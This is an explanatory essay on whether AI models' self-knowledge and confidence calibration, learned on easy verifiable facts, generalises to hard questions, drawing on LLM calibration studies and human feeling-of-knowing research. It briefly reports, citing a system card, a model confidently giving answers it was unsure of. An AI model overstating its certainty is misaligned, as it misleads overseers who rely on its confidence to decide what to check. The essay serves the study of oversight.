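# Can self-knowledge learned on easy facts be trusted on hard questions?

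## What does it mean to know what you know, and why does oversight depend on it?

In research on confidence, self-knowledge means knowing which questions one can answer correctly. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1960s as part of metacognition, their word for how people monitor and control their own thinking. AI researchers now study it in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Both fields use much the same method, in which researchers ask a person or model a question, ask how likely the answer is to be right, and then check the answer.

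Suppose a model names the town where a footballer was born and gives its confidence as 90%. This is an attribute lookup, a question that asks for one stored property of a named thing, and anyone can check the answer in a minute. The same model then judges a forty-step mathematical argument to be sound, again with 90% confidence. Checking that judgment could take a specialist days. If an overseer, meaning anyone who has to decide whether to rely on the model's output, has checked a thousand birthplace answers and found that about nine in ten of those given with 90% confidence were right, they have good reason to trust the model's confidence about the next footballer's birthplace. It is much less clear that this record gives them any reason to trust its confidence about the argument, which is where they need the help.

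Language models also readily give high confidence scores. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small, freely downloadable models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on factual lookups and maths problems. Of 15,000 replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher.

A model's confidence means different things before and after it answers. Beforehand, it is an estimate of the chance that the model will get the question right, and afterwards, of the chance that the particular answer it gave is right. Either estimate may rest on outward signs, such as a familiar name, rather than on any inspection of what is in memory. Little happens between the two estimates when the model only has to look up a fact, but on a long problem it may find a neat solution or get lost halfway, which gives the later estimate more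 evidence to draw on. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models to state both. On question sets outside the training material, their smaller model's confidence shifted slightly in the right direction after it answered, rising by about 5 points on average when the answer was correct and falling by a little under 4 when it was wrong.

### Calibration and discrimination

Stated confidence can be good in two separate ways. Calibration means that confidence matches the share of answers that are right, so about 70% of the answers given at 70% confidence should be correct. Discrimination, which psychologists often call metacognitive sensitivity, means that right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones.

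Twenty answers are enough to show how researchers measure both. Imagine a model that uses only three levels of confidence, with these results:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 6 | 3 | 3 | 50% | 10 points |
| 30% | 4 | 1 | 3 | 25% | 5 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the gaps, weighted by group size. Here it is (10 × 10 + 6 × 10 + 4 × 5) / 20 = 9 points, usually written 0.09. Zero would mean perfect calibration. The model is somewhat overconfident at every level.

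The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right answer and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets one would win, with ties counting half. The table has 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones, which makes 96 pairs. Each of the eight right answers at 90% beats the six wrong answers at 60% or 30%, for 48 wins. Each of the three right answers at 60% beats the three wrong answers at 30%, for 9 more. Another 28 pairs are ties, which count as 14 wins. The total is 71 out of 96, or 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

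A second model could give the same twenty answers, each with 60% confidence. Because 12 of the 20 are right, its ECE is zero, which is better than that of the model in the table. But all 96 pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. An overseer with time to check ten answers from the model in the table would check the ten at 60% or below and find six of the eight errors. With the second model, the overseer would have to pick ten answers at random and would find four errors on average.

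This happens in practice. Finlay and colleagues compared several training methods on a model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). On maths problems, one method gave an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.508, while their own gave an ECE of 0.022 and an AUROC of 0.797. The two methods would look equal on calibration alone. Ghosh and colleagues found a milder form of the problem on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. Stated confidence, once calibrated, had an ECE of 0.037 because it stayed close to that average. Agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question had a worse ECE, 0.070, but was about twice as good at separating groups of questions with different accuracy.

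A model can also rank its answers well but be badly calibrated. Suppose it gives 99% confidence on all twelve of its right answers and 95% on all eight of its wrong ones. Its AUROC would be 1, but its ECE would be 0.386, which is very poor. An overseer who had seen which answers were wrong could still learn to read "95%" as "wrong". AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so stretching or shrinking the scale doesn't change it, but can correct the calibration. Poor calibration is therefore easier to fix than poor ranking, provided that somebody has marked answers of the relevant kind.

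Some researchers prefer the Brier score because it reflects both qualities. It is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The model in the table scores 0.20, and the one whose confidence is always 60% scores 0.24.

Good calibration and AUROC scores can still mislead. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a simulated estimator that uses only the difficulty of each question and ignores the answer. It has perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.83, only because right answers are more common on easy questions. It could not distinguish good answers from bad ones to the same question. Averages over mixed material can also hide poor calibration on particular topics. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), one model tested in Portuguese had an ECE of 0.045 overall but 0.312 on items about dates and times. Chance raises ECE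 in small groups, which accounts for part of that difference but probably not most of it.

### What overseers do with a confidence figure

The simplest use of self-knowledge is abstention, where the model declines to answer if its confidence is below some level. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, give the example of a clinical system that says "I don't know" when the evidence conflicts or key patient information is missing, so that the case goes to a clinician. Where to set the level depends on how bad a mistake would be. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a test of factual recall on which a right answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses one and an abstention scores zero. Answering therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above one half. Opus 5 gave more right answers than its predecessor, but more wrong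 ones too. Anthropic also reported "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

Models do not always act on their stated confidence. Ghosh and colleagues also let their models answer or pass, with one point for a right answer and minus two for a wrong one. An answer with a 90% chance of being right gains 0.7 points on average. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions where their stated confidence was 90% or more.

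A second use is to hand the case over to a human or a stronger model. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out when this is worthwhile. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) times the cost of an error. Handing over has a fixed cost in someone's time. The model should therefore hand over whenever p is below 1 − (cost of handing over / cost of an error). If an error costs four times as much as a handover, the threshold is 75%; if it costs twenty times as much, the threshold is 95%. A model that is 90% sure should act in the first case and hand over in the second.

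The rule assumes perfect calibration. A model with 90% stated confidence but 70% accuracy will act at the 75% threshold when it should hand over the decision. Calibration on average is not enough. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred from how often OpenAI's GPT-5-mini escalated that its overall estimate of its own accuracy was about 80%, close to the actual 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by 38 points under one set of conditions for judging loan applications, and overestimated it by 27 points under one set for judging toxic comments. A manager who relied on the average would get needless referrals on some loans and unflagged errors on some comments.

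Handing over to a stronger model works the same way, and the confidence doesn't have to come from the model's own report. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) describes a system that answers business questions by writing database queries. A small statistical formula scores each query on features such as its length. If the score is low, the system passes the question to a larger model or gives no answer.

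Confidence can also decide which outputs a person checks. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran language models on six kinds of document work from regulated finance and measured how much of the output a reviewer would have to read to keep remaining errors below 1%. Without stated confidence, the reviewer had to read everything. When the models had to cite a source and state a confidence for each item, this fell to 49%. Ahuja set the confidence cut-off on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, where it kept errors within the limit in 17 of 20 set-ups. The saving relied on marked examples of the same work. On summaries of real company filings, the AUROC was 0.52, so confidence was almost no help in deciding what to skip.

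Reading only the doubtful items also means never catching confident errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) recommends sampling from every level of confidence and weighting the results by the number of answers at each level. This gives a sound estimate of overall accuracy even if the confidence is badly calibrated. With 200 checks, the estimate of the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a large multiple-choice test was typically off by about 2.5 points. The method estimates how many answers are wrong but does not find them all, and somebody still has to be able to mark the 200 sampled answers.

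### Four ways in which a new question can differ

All these uses depend on confidence behaving on new questions as it did on the questions where it was measured. It did not for the near-constant model in the study by Finlay and colleagues. On maths problems like those it trained on, the model was right 83% of the time and had an ECE of 0.023. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult, it still stated high confidence but was right only 5% of the time, and its ECE was 0.756. Because the move from maths to SimpleQA changed the subject, the difficulty and the kind of thinking together, the result cannot show which change made its calibration worse.

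The new question may be about another subject. A model that learned to judge its confidence on footballers' birthplaces may then have to judge it on the melting points of chemical compounds. The task is still a lookup, but a sign that worked for footballers, such as how famous the player is, may have no good counterpart in chemistry.

A new question may be harder even if its subject and form stay the same, as when it asks where an obscure goalkeeper of the 1930s was born instead of a World Cup captain. Accuracy drops on harder questions, so confidence has to drop too for the model to stay calibrated. The imaginary model that always gives 60% confidence would go from an ECE of zero to 0.40 on a set where it got only 20% right, even though the model had not changed.

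A hard question may call for reasoning instead of recall. To be 90% sure that all forty steps of an argument are sound, one needs to be about 99.7% sure of each step, if mistakes in different steps are independent. At 99% per step, confidence in the whole argument falls to 67%. A question about someone's birthplace doesn't require combining confidence across steps in this way. There is some evidence that the useful signs of whether a model knows the answer also differ. Ghosh and colleagues trained a simple classifier, which saw only the words of each question, to predict whether a model's repeated answers would agree with one another. Its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.89 on lookups and from 0.50 to 0.63 on grade-school word problems, with competition maths mostly in between. Wording was therefore generally a better predictor of consistency for lookups than for maths problems, though consistent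 answers can still be wrong.

Finally, there may be no way to check the answers. Every figure in the worked example depended on the "Right" and "Wrong" columns. Without them, nobody can calculate ECE or AUROC, notice when either has gotten worse, or set a cut-off. A faulty check may be worse than none. One of Ahuja's answer keys contained an error that marked two models down for correct answers and made a third look perfect because that model had made the same error. Ahuja found it only because the result looked implausible.

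These changes can occur separately. The question about the obscure goalkeeper is hard but needs only recall, and a parish register may contain the answer. A two-line sum needs reasoning but is easy and quick to check. What a medieval king privately said to his brother is a plain fact, but there may be no record to confirm it. So evidence about one change is not evidence about the others. If confidence learned on questions about footballers stays accurate on chemical compounds, that is a good sign about new subjects. It doesn't show whether confidence will stay accurate on the forty-step argument, which is also harder, requires reasoning, and may be impossible for anyone to check.

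## What do people go by when they feel that they know an answer?

Whether confidence that is accurate on one kind of question will be accurate on another depends on what it is based on. Psychologists have studied this most closely in the feeling of knowing, which is the judgment people make, before producing an answer, that they know it or would recognise it. Someone who can't recall an actor's name may still be sure they could pick it out of a list, and they are often right. This is puzzling because they seem to know something about what is in their memory without being able to retrieve it.

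In *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, Hart (1965) asked people to recall the answers to a set of questions. For each answer they couldn't recall, they judged whether they would recognise it. Then they took a multiple-choice test. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, the feeling of knowing was a fairly accurate guide to which answers they would recognise. The groups were small, but many later studies had similar results. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) found that the feeling also predicts how well people relearn answers they have failed to recall.

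Hart's explanation is now called trace access, a trace being whatever learning leaves in memory. On this view, the mind has a monitor that detects whether the trace of an answer is there, even when the search for the answer fails. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares the monitor to the directory on a computer disk, which shows whether a file exists without anyone having to open it. Hart thought such a monitor would help people with fallible memories by saving them from searching for things they had never learned and from relearning things already in memory.

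If the feeling came from checking a directory of what is in memory, it should carry over from one kind of question to another. A directory lists a file whatever the file is about, so a feeling that had proved reliable on footballers' birthplaces should be about as reliable on the melting points of chemical compounds. The rival view is that people have no directory and infer from cues that they probably know the answer. A cue can be present when the answer is not, so on this view the feeling is only as reliable as the cues.

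### The familiarity of the question

One possible cue is how familiar the question's words or subject are. Lynne Reder tested this in the late 1980s with a task modelled on a quiz show, in which people had to decide very quickly whether they could answer a question. Beforehand, they had judged how common various words were, and some of those words later appeared in the questions. According to *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001), briefly seeing the words beforehand made people more likely to think that they could answer, but no more likely to recall or recognise the answer.

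Reder and Ritter (1992) found much the same with arithmetic. Their participants had to say at once whether they already knew the answer to a problem or would have to work it out. People who had often seen 25 + 39 became more likely to say they knew the answer to 25 × 39, a problem they had never seen. In other experiments that Koriat and Levy-Sadot review, making an unanswerable question more familiar made people slower to answer "don't know" and led more of them to claim knowledge they didn't have.

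These results leave open whether the feeling also reflects memory for the answer itself. To test this, Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim (1993) had people learn two lists of word pairs, one after the other. The first word of each pair was the cue, and the second was the target people later had to recall. When they could not recall a target from the second list, they judged whether they would recognise it. The table shows the four designs with invented words. B′ stands for a target related to the original one.

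| Design | First list | Second list | Feeling if it follows memory for the target | Feeling if it follows familiarity of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B, A-B | river–candle | river–candle | Strongest, because people study the pair twice | Strong |
| A-B, A-B′ | river–candle | river–lantern | Fairly strong, because the old target is a help | Strong |
| A-B, A-D | river–candle | river–tiger | Weakest, because the old target gets in the way | Strong |
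| A-B, C-D | river–candle | garden–tiger | In between, with neither help nor interference | Weak |

The two theories' predictions differ most for the last two rows. "River" is already a familiar cue when people see it with "tiger", but they have studied the new pair only once, and "candle" interferes with remembering it. If the feeling of knowing depends on memory for the target, it should be weaker for "river–tiger" than for "garden–tiger". If it depends on how familiar the cue is, it should be stronger, and as strong as for a pair studied twice.

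Koriat and Levy-Sadot report that the feeling of knowing was stronger when the same cue words appeared on both lists, and that repeating the target words did not strengthen it. But they also point out that in one of the experiments, repeating the cues led people to produce more answers, both right and wrong, so a familiar cue may have strengthened the feeling partly by bringing more to mind.

Familiarity can raise people's confidence even when the familiar thing isn't part of the question. In *Metamemory in a Familiar Place*, Hanczakowski, Zawadzka and colleagues (2016) showed students word pairs on top of photographs. In one experiment, 52 students first rated some other photographs for pleasantness. When they later could not recall a cue word's partner, they put their chance of recognising it about 9 points higher, out of 100, if one of these photographs was behind the cue than if the photograph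 was new. They also spent longer searching for the word when the photograph was familiar, but their judgments were no more accurate.

### How much comes to mind

Familiar cues cannot explain every feeling of knowing, because people have such feelings even when there is no real question to be familiar with. Koriat proposed that these feelings come from the search for the answer. Even when the search fails, it can turn up partial information, such as a first letter, a similar name or a memory of reading about the subject. People can't tell directly which pieces are right, so the feeling grows with the number of pieces and how easily they came to mind. Someone may feel that they know the capital of Sweden because they can recall the capital of Denmark.

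According to the accessibility model, the pieces of information that come to mind strengthen the feeling of knowing whether they are right or wrong, but only the right ones tend to go with having the answer in memory. The same process therefore explains both why the feeling can be accurate and why it can mislead.

Koriat tested this with a task that let him count how many parts of an answer people recalled. Thirty students saw a string of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second, named ink colours for 18 seconds, and then reported as many of the letters as they could. They earned a point for each correct letter but nothing on that trial if any letter was wrong, which gave them a reason to leave out letters they doubted. They then estimated, from 0 to 100, their chance of recognising the string among eight alternatives, and took that recognition test.

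| Letters reported | Average stated chance of recognising the string | Strings recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 12% |
| 1 | 21 | 53% |
| 2 | 40 | 51% |
| 3 | 64 | 70% |
| 4 | 88 | 90% |

Guessing would give 12.5%. The feeling of knowing rose with the number of letters reported, but the table does not separate right letters from wrong ones. When Koriat compared reports with equal numbers of wrong letters, those with more right letters came with a stronger feeling in all 20 comparisons. Among reports with equal numbers of right letters, those with more wrong letters came with a stronger feeling in 19 of 20. Recognition, by contrast, mostly rose with the number of right letters and fell with the number of wrong ones.

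Earlier experiments had missed this because of their scoring method. Blake (1973) had people memorise strings of three letters. They expected to recognise the string 32% of the time when they had recalled none of its letters, and 73% when they had recalled two. But Blake made everyone report three letters and counted only the right ones. The result is therefore what we would expect if people could tell which of their letters were right, which was the point in dispute.

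Vaguer partial memories have a similar effect. In another of Koriat's experiments, people who could not recall a word could choose to name one of its attributes. They put their chance of recognising the word at 50% on average if they named the right attribute, 47% if they named the wrong one and 35% if they named none. In that experiment, though, the feeling of knowing did not predict recognition at all.

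### When the answer that comes to mind is wrong

Strings of consonants differ greatly from general knowledge, so Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, gave 36 students 95 quiz-style questions, including many that he expected to mislead them. For each question, he measured the share of students who gave any answer and the share of those answers that were right. Fourteen students answered "Who was the first Roman emperor?", and none of them were right (it was Augustus). Only six answered a question about Bob Dylan's original family name, but all six were right (Zimmerman).

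The students' feeling that they knew an answer depended mostly on whether they could give one, right or wrong. They put their chance of picking the right answer from four choices at 95% after giving a right answer, 84% after giving a wrong one and 59% after giving none. Even students who gave no answer felt more strongly that they knew it when many other students had answered the question. This remained true when Koriat compared sets of questions with the same share of right answers. Presumably, a question that prompts answers in some people brings partial information to mind in others.

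He then separated the 52 questions that drew mostly right answers from the 37 that drew mostly wrong ones, which he called deceptive. On the first group, the gamma correlation between feeling and recognition was 0.69. Gamma runs from −1 to 1 and, like AUROC, compares pairs of answers, but it leaves out ties. A gamma of 0.69 means that the stronger feeling went with the right answer in about 85% of the untied pairs. On the deceptive questions, gamma was −0.05, which is no better than guessing. When students had a strong feeling about a deceptive question, they put their chance of picking the right answer at 94% on average, but they picked it only 30.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

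One of these deceptive questions asked which US state Yale University is in. Of the Israeli students who were asked, 42% gave an answer, naming nine different states but never Connecticut. Those who gave no answer put their chance of recognising the right one at 45%, but only 8% did. In Koriat and Levy-Sadot's account of another group, who were asked about the College of William and Mary, no one gave an answer and the feeling of knowing was weak. Both questions had the same number of states to choose from, but Yale's fame made its question seem like one the students ought to be able to answer, and the names of well-known states came easily once they began to search. The students therefore had both cues without the knowledge that usually goes with them.

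In a second experiment, Koriat examined whether having several competing answers in mind makes people less sure that they know the right one. The 30 students had five seconds to judge each question, before deliberately searching for an answer. Their ratings averaged 78% both for deceptive questions that had drawn four or more different wrong answers in the first experiment and for those that had drawn three or fewer. This comparison assumes that a question that divides a group also brings conflicting ideas to each person's mind. If so, these quick judgments reflected how much came to mind, but not whether those ideas agreed.

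The second experiment also separated feeling from knowledge most clearly. Koriat matched the deceptive questions with ordinary ones that drew about as many answers, but mostly correct ones. The students' ratings averaged 76% for both kinds. Given two choices, they picked the right answer 73% of the time on the ordinary questions but only 44% on the deceptive ones. Within the deceptive set, gamma was −0.18, so a stronger feeling went with a slightly lower chance of being right.

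### How the two cues combine

Familiarity and accessibility began as rival explanations, but the Yale example suggests that they work together. In Koriat and Levy-Sadot's model, familiarity acts almost at once. People give up on a question that seems unfamiliar before much can come to mind. If the question seems familiar, they search, and whatever they find adds to their feeling that they know the answer. They may then reason from what they have found that they ought to know the answer, or that a candidate answer is implausible.

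They tested the model with questions in sets of four. One set asked who composed the music for *Swan Lake* and who choreographed it, then asked the same about *The Legend of Joseph*, a much less familiar ballet. Most people can name more composers than choreographers. In a preliminary study, students given 40 seconds named about seven members of the larger categories and two of the smaller ones. A larger category should bring more candidates to mind and so strengthen the feeling of knowing the answer, even though having more candidates also makes it harder to settle on the right one.

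Forty students put their chance of recognising the answer at 49% on average when the subject was familiar and 33% when it was not. The averages were 45% for large categories and 38% for small ones, and category size mattered mainly when the subject was familiar, as the model predicts. The same pattern appeared in eight sets of four questions in which nobody recalled any of the answers. Those students were probably not detecting traces of the answers, since none of them seemed to have the answers in memory.

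There is good evidence that familiarity and accessibility both count, but the order in which they act is less certain. If accessibility acts only after a search, category size should make little difference to snap judgments. Yet people who responded about two seconds after a question appeared said they would know the answer to 48% of the large-category questions and 35% of the small-category ones. In a still faster version, the figures were 55% and 48%. Koriat and Levy-Sadot suggest that reading a question brings some associations to mind before any deliberate search. This is plausible, but they added it to explain a result they had not predicted. Schwartz and Smith (1997) had also found the opposite pattern in a study of names on the tip of the tongue, in which the amount of information mattered only when the cue was unfamiliar.

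### The case for some direct access

Supporters of trace access can still point to several findings. In Koriat's 1995 experiment, students had a stronger feeling that they knew the answer after right answers than after wrong ones (95% against 84%). If they had no way of telling right answers from wrong ones, there should have been no difference. Koriat replies that right answers come to mind more quickly and that people take speed as a sign of being right. He had found both effects with letter strings, but he did not time the answers to these quiz questions, so his explanation remains a conjecture here.

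People also know something about themselves that others can't see. Nelson and Narens (1990) had observers watch another person try to recall answers, so that they could see the person's face and how long each answer took. The observers predicted better than chance which answers the person would recognise, but the person's own feeling was a better predictor. *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance* (Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues, 1986) instead compared each person's feeling with the average feeling of a group and with the difficulty of the question. Koriat accepts that people have private information of this sort, and thinks it consists of the scraps that come to mind.

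If Koriat is right, an observer who could see the scraps should predict recognition as well as the person does. He tested this on the letter strings with the simple rule that students would recognise any string for which they had reported at least three letters. The rule was right 72% of the time, against 61% for the students' own feelings. That comparison is unfair to the students, because Koriat counted only the stronger half of each student's feelings as a "yes", even for students who recognised nearly every string. A fairer comparison uses gamma, which was 0.58 for the rule and 0.55 for the feelings.

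The feeling and the letter count could predict recognition equally well for partly different reasons, so the feeling may still contain something beyond the letter count even if they tie. A rough calculation from Koriat's average correlations, holding the letter count constant, puts the correlation between feeling and recognition at about 0.14 in his first experiment and 0.04 in his second. A separate monitor, if there is one, adds little here, and the ease with which the letters came to mind could account for the remaining correlation.

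If the feeling of knowing came from detecting a memory trace, it should also get stronger when the trace does. Showing people the target word in advance usually doesn't strengthen the feeling, which counts against trace access. But Koriat acknowledges that some studies found a stronger feeling when the target was easier to remember. He suggests that in those studies the link between cue and target had become stronger too, so the cue brought more to mind. A supporter of trace access could reply that this explanation is hard to distinguish from detecting a stronger trace.

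The two sides partly agree. The letters that a student recalls from FKDR are pieces of the memory itself, so the feeling of knowing depends partly on what is stored. The accessibility model denies only that the feeling can draw on the memory without a search. In this model, if the search turns up the wrong material, there is no separate monitor to detect whether the right answer is stored. The results on deceptive questions are strong evidence for this.

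### Why the feeling is usually right

Koriat argues that the feeling of knowing can work well even if people can't inspect their memories directly, because memory is usually right when it produces anything at all. People who have learned something tend to recall it correctly or draw a blank, and less often recall something wrong. In his first experiment, 89% of the letters that students reported were right. The total number of letters reported correlated 0.83 with the number of right ones and zero with the number of wrong ones. Students who went by the total were therefore in effect going by the number of right letters, although they couldn't directly tell which letters were right.

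Familiarity works for a similar reason. People mostly find a subject familiar because they have read or heard about it, and they have usually picked up some facts as well. Someone who follows football will recognise a player's name and also be more likely to know where the player was born.

An example shows how much depends on the questions. Suppose someone feels they know the answer whenever any answer comes to mind, which happens on 60 questions out of 100. They then take a test with two choices per question, the right answer and the most common wrong one. They pick the answer that came to mind on those 60 questions and guess on the other 40.

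| | Ordinary questions | Deceptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right when an answer had come to mind | 54 of 60 (90%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Right when none had | 20 of 40 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| AUROC of the feeling | 0.75 | 0.33 |

This person seems to have a good sense of what they know on the ordinary questions, but on the deceptive ones they are more likely to be right when they draw a blank than when they feel that they know. They follow the same rule on both kinds of question and feel that they know equally often. This is probably why Koriat's students had a negative gamma when they had only two choices. A student with no idea had an even chance of guessing right, while a student with a wrong idea was likely to find it among the choices and pick it.

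The mixture of questions affects how accurate the feeling of knowing seems, even when no questions are deceptive. If every question is easy, there are few failures for the feeling to predict, and it will seem inaccurate. Koriat points out that adding hopeless questions, such as the maiden name of Columbus's grandmother, raises the correlation because people rightly feel that they don't know the answers, although nobody has become any better at judging what they know. An overall score would not have revealed the deceptive questions in the 1995 experiment either, since gamma across all 95 questions was a respectable 0.49.

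Confidence after answering can go wrong in the same way. In an earlier study that Koriat describes, English speakers chose translations for words in unrelated foreign languages and then rated their confidence. Their confidence was higher for right answers on the words that most people got right, but higher for wrong answers on the words that most people got wrong.

The accuracy of the feeling therefore depends on how well the cues suit the questions, and not on the person alone. If someone judges well which footballers' birthplaces they know, that is evidence that familiar names and answers that come easily go with knowledge of football. The same cues may work in another field that the person has learned in much the same way. They will mislead where famous names attract popular mistakes, and they may be of little use where the answer has to be worked out. Koriat notes that when the solution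 to a problem tends to come all at once, whatever comes to mind beforehand may be a poor guide to whether someone will solve it.

People may also be unable to notice the change. The students who rated both ordinary and deceptive questions at 76% could not have told the two kinds apart by how strongly they felt they knew the answer.

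## When people are trained to judge their confidence, does the skill carry over to other tasks?

In calibration training, people answer a batch of questions, state how likely each answer is to be right, and then see how often they were right at each level of confidence. This feedback can show them when a feeling of knowing is misleading. Many soon learn to judge their confidence well on the kind of question they practise, but it is harder to establish whether what they learn helps them on other tasks.

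### Early calibration training

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions, with detailed feedback after each session. Calibration improved considerably, and almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had much the same result. About a third of the people seemed to use probabilities well on some tasks before training.

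*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports that overconfidence (average confidence minus the share of answers that were right) fell from 6.3 points to 2.0 among 12 of the trained people. The average squared gap between their confidence and accuracy fell from 0.015 to 0.005. By a rough calculation, someone with perfect calibration would score almost 0.005 through chance alone on 200 answers sorted into six levels of confidence, so these people had little room left to improve their calibration on the questions they practised on.

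The trained people did less well on other tasks. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff report modest gains on several related tasks that also involved stating probabilities, and no gain on two others. According to Koriat and colleagues, the training did not carry over to tasks where people stated probabilities in the same way but about different content.

Because the improvement came so quickly, Koriat and colleagues suggest that people had mainly learned to make simple adjustments to the numbers they reported. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* gives the example of someone who learns that they are right only 65% of the time when they feel 80% sure, and starts to report 65% instead. This correction works on any task where they are still right 65% of the time when they feel 80% sure. On questions where they are right 80% of the time when they feel that sure, it makes them underconfident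 by 15 points. It also doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, since rescaling their confidence leaves their AUROC unchanged.

Koriat and colleagues also tried a method that needs no feedback. They had 68 people answer ten two-choice questions normally, then ten more after listing reasons for and against each choice. Overconfidence fell from 9.1 points to 2.8, an improvement roughly as large as the one from 11 sessions of training. In a follow-up experiment, people wrote down just one or two reasons. Calibration barely changed when they gave a reason for their answer, but improved when they gave a reason against it. People could look for reasons against their answers on any subject, so this habit might carry over better than a numerical correction. But Koriat and colleagues tested it only on quiz questions, and only while people were being told to do it.

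### Training on brightness, testing on memory

Almost forty years later, *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues, 2019) reported that training on one task improved people's confidence judgments on a very different one. The researchers recruited people online and analysed the results of 61 who completed all ten sessions. In the trained task, people saw two images and chose the brighter one. In the untrained task, they studied a series of images and then picked which of two they had seen before. Each task had one version with words and one with abstract shapes. After every choice, people rated their confidence from 1 (very low) to 4 (very high).

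Everyone did all four versions in the first and last sessions. In the eight sessions between, they practised only the brightness task, with either words or shapes, for a total of 2,160 trials. After every 27 trials, the 29 people in the experimental group received points for how well their confidence matched their accuracy, while the 32 in the control group received them for reaching harder levels of the brightness task. On every version except word memory, the program adjusted the difficulty to keep people right about 75% of the time. Keeping accuracy steady mattered because people can more easily tell their right answers from their wrong ones when the task is easier.

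The confidence score was one minus the Brier score, with the four ratings treated as a 0%, 33%, 67% and 100% chance of being right.

| Rating | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average if someone always gives this rating and is right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

The last column shows that people could improve their score without learning anything about which of their answers were right. Someone who gave 2s and 3s at random, half the time each, would average 0.72 and could raise this to 0.81 by always giving 3s.

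For this reason, Carpenter and colleagues also measured average confidence and metacognitive efficiency separately. Efficiency is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, relative to how well they do the task. A value of 1 means their confidence is as informative as their performance would allow.

The next table converts their test statistics to a common scale, the average change divided by the standard deviation of people's individual changes. It covers all four versions of the tasks, trained and untrained.

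| Measure | Feedback on confidence | Feedback on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | Rose by 0.94 | Fell by 0.64 |
| Average confidence | Rose by 1.60 | No significant change |
| Efficiency | Rose by 0.48 | No significant change |

The confidence score rose about as much on the memory task as on the brightness task, and the data favoured equal gains over unequal ones by about ten to one. For efficiency alone, the odds were close to even, so the experiment doesn't show whether people got better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on the memory task. Carpenter and colleagues note that efficiency on that task was already high, which may have left little room for improvement. The evidence that the skill carried over to memory therefore comes from the confidence score, which people can raise just by giving higher ratings.

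If the training had improved one general skill, one might also expect the people who gained most on brightness to have gained most on memory. Carpenter and colleagues found no evidence of this, although with 29 people they could easily have missed a moderate link.

They used simulations to check whether higher ratings alone could explain the gain in efficiency. Shifting people's ratings from before the training upwards raised the confidence score, as expected, but lowered efficiency. Since people's actual efficiency had gone up, they concluded that people had become better at judging their own answers, at least on the brightness task.

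### A change of scale

Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, doubted this because the change was so sudden. They reanalysed the data and found that the experimental group's average confidence jumped between the last five trials of the first session and the first five of the second, before people had much chance to learn. Efficiency had also risen by the first training session. From then until the final test, it rose no more in the experimental group than in the control group, with odds of almost four to one in favour of no difference.

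They suggest two explanations. One is that the first session offered no points for performance, so people may have raised their ratings when rewards began. The other is that the meaning of the ratings had changed. With two choices, a pure guess is right half the time, so in the first session a rating of 1 would naturally have meant "I'm guessing". Under the scoring used in training, a 1 meant certainty of being wrong. People rarely feel certain they have just made a mistake in a task like this, so they had good reason to stop using low ratings.

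A change in how people use the ratings could also raise measured efficiency. Rouy and colleagues argue that people may find it easier to apply a consistent standard when they mostly choose between two ratings instead of four. Carpenter's simulations don't rule this out, because they moved existing ratings up the scale and couldn't show whether people who used fewer ratings would use them more consistently.

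Rouy and colleagues then ran the experiment again with points and a 50% to 100% rating scale in every session. They trained 18 new people on confidence and compared them with the original control group. The odds were about six to one against any extra gain in efficiency. Average confidence during training was as high as in the original experimental group even though the scale no longer changed, so they think the rewards were probably the main cause of the jump in confidence.

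This is good evidence against the original explanation, but it isn't decisive. By a rough calculation, a comparison of this size would have only about a 60% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one first reported. The new group may also have started with higher efficiency, which would have left less room to improve. Rouy and colleagues tested efficiency and average confidence, but not the confidence score that had seemed to carry over to memory. Stephen Fleming, one of Carpenter's co-authors, shared the original materials and commented on a draft of the new paper.

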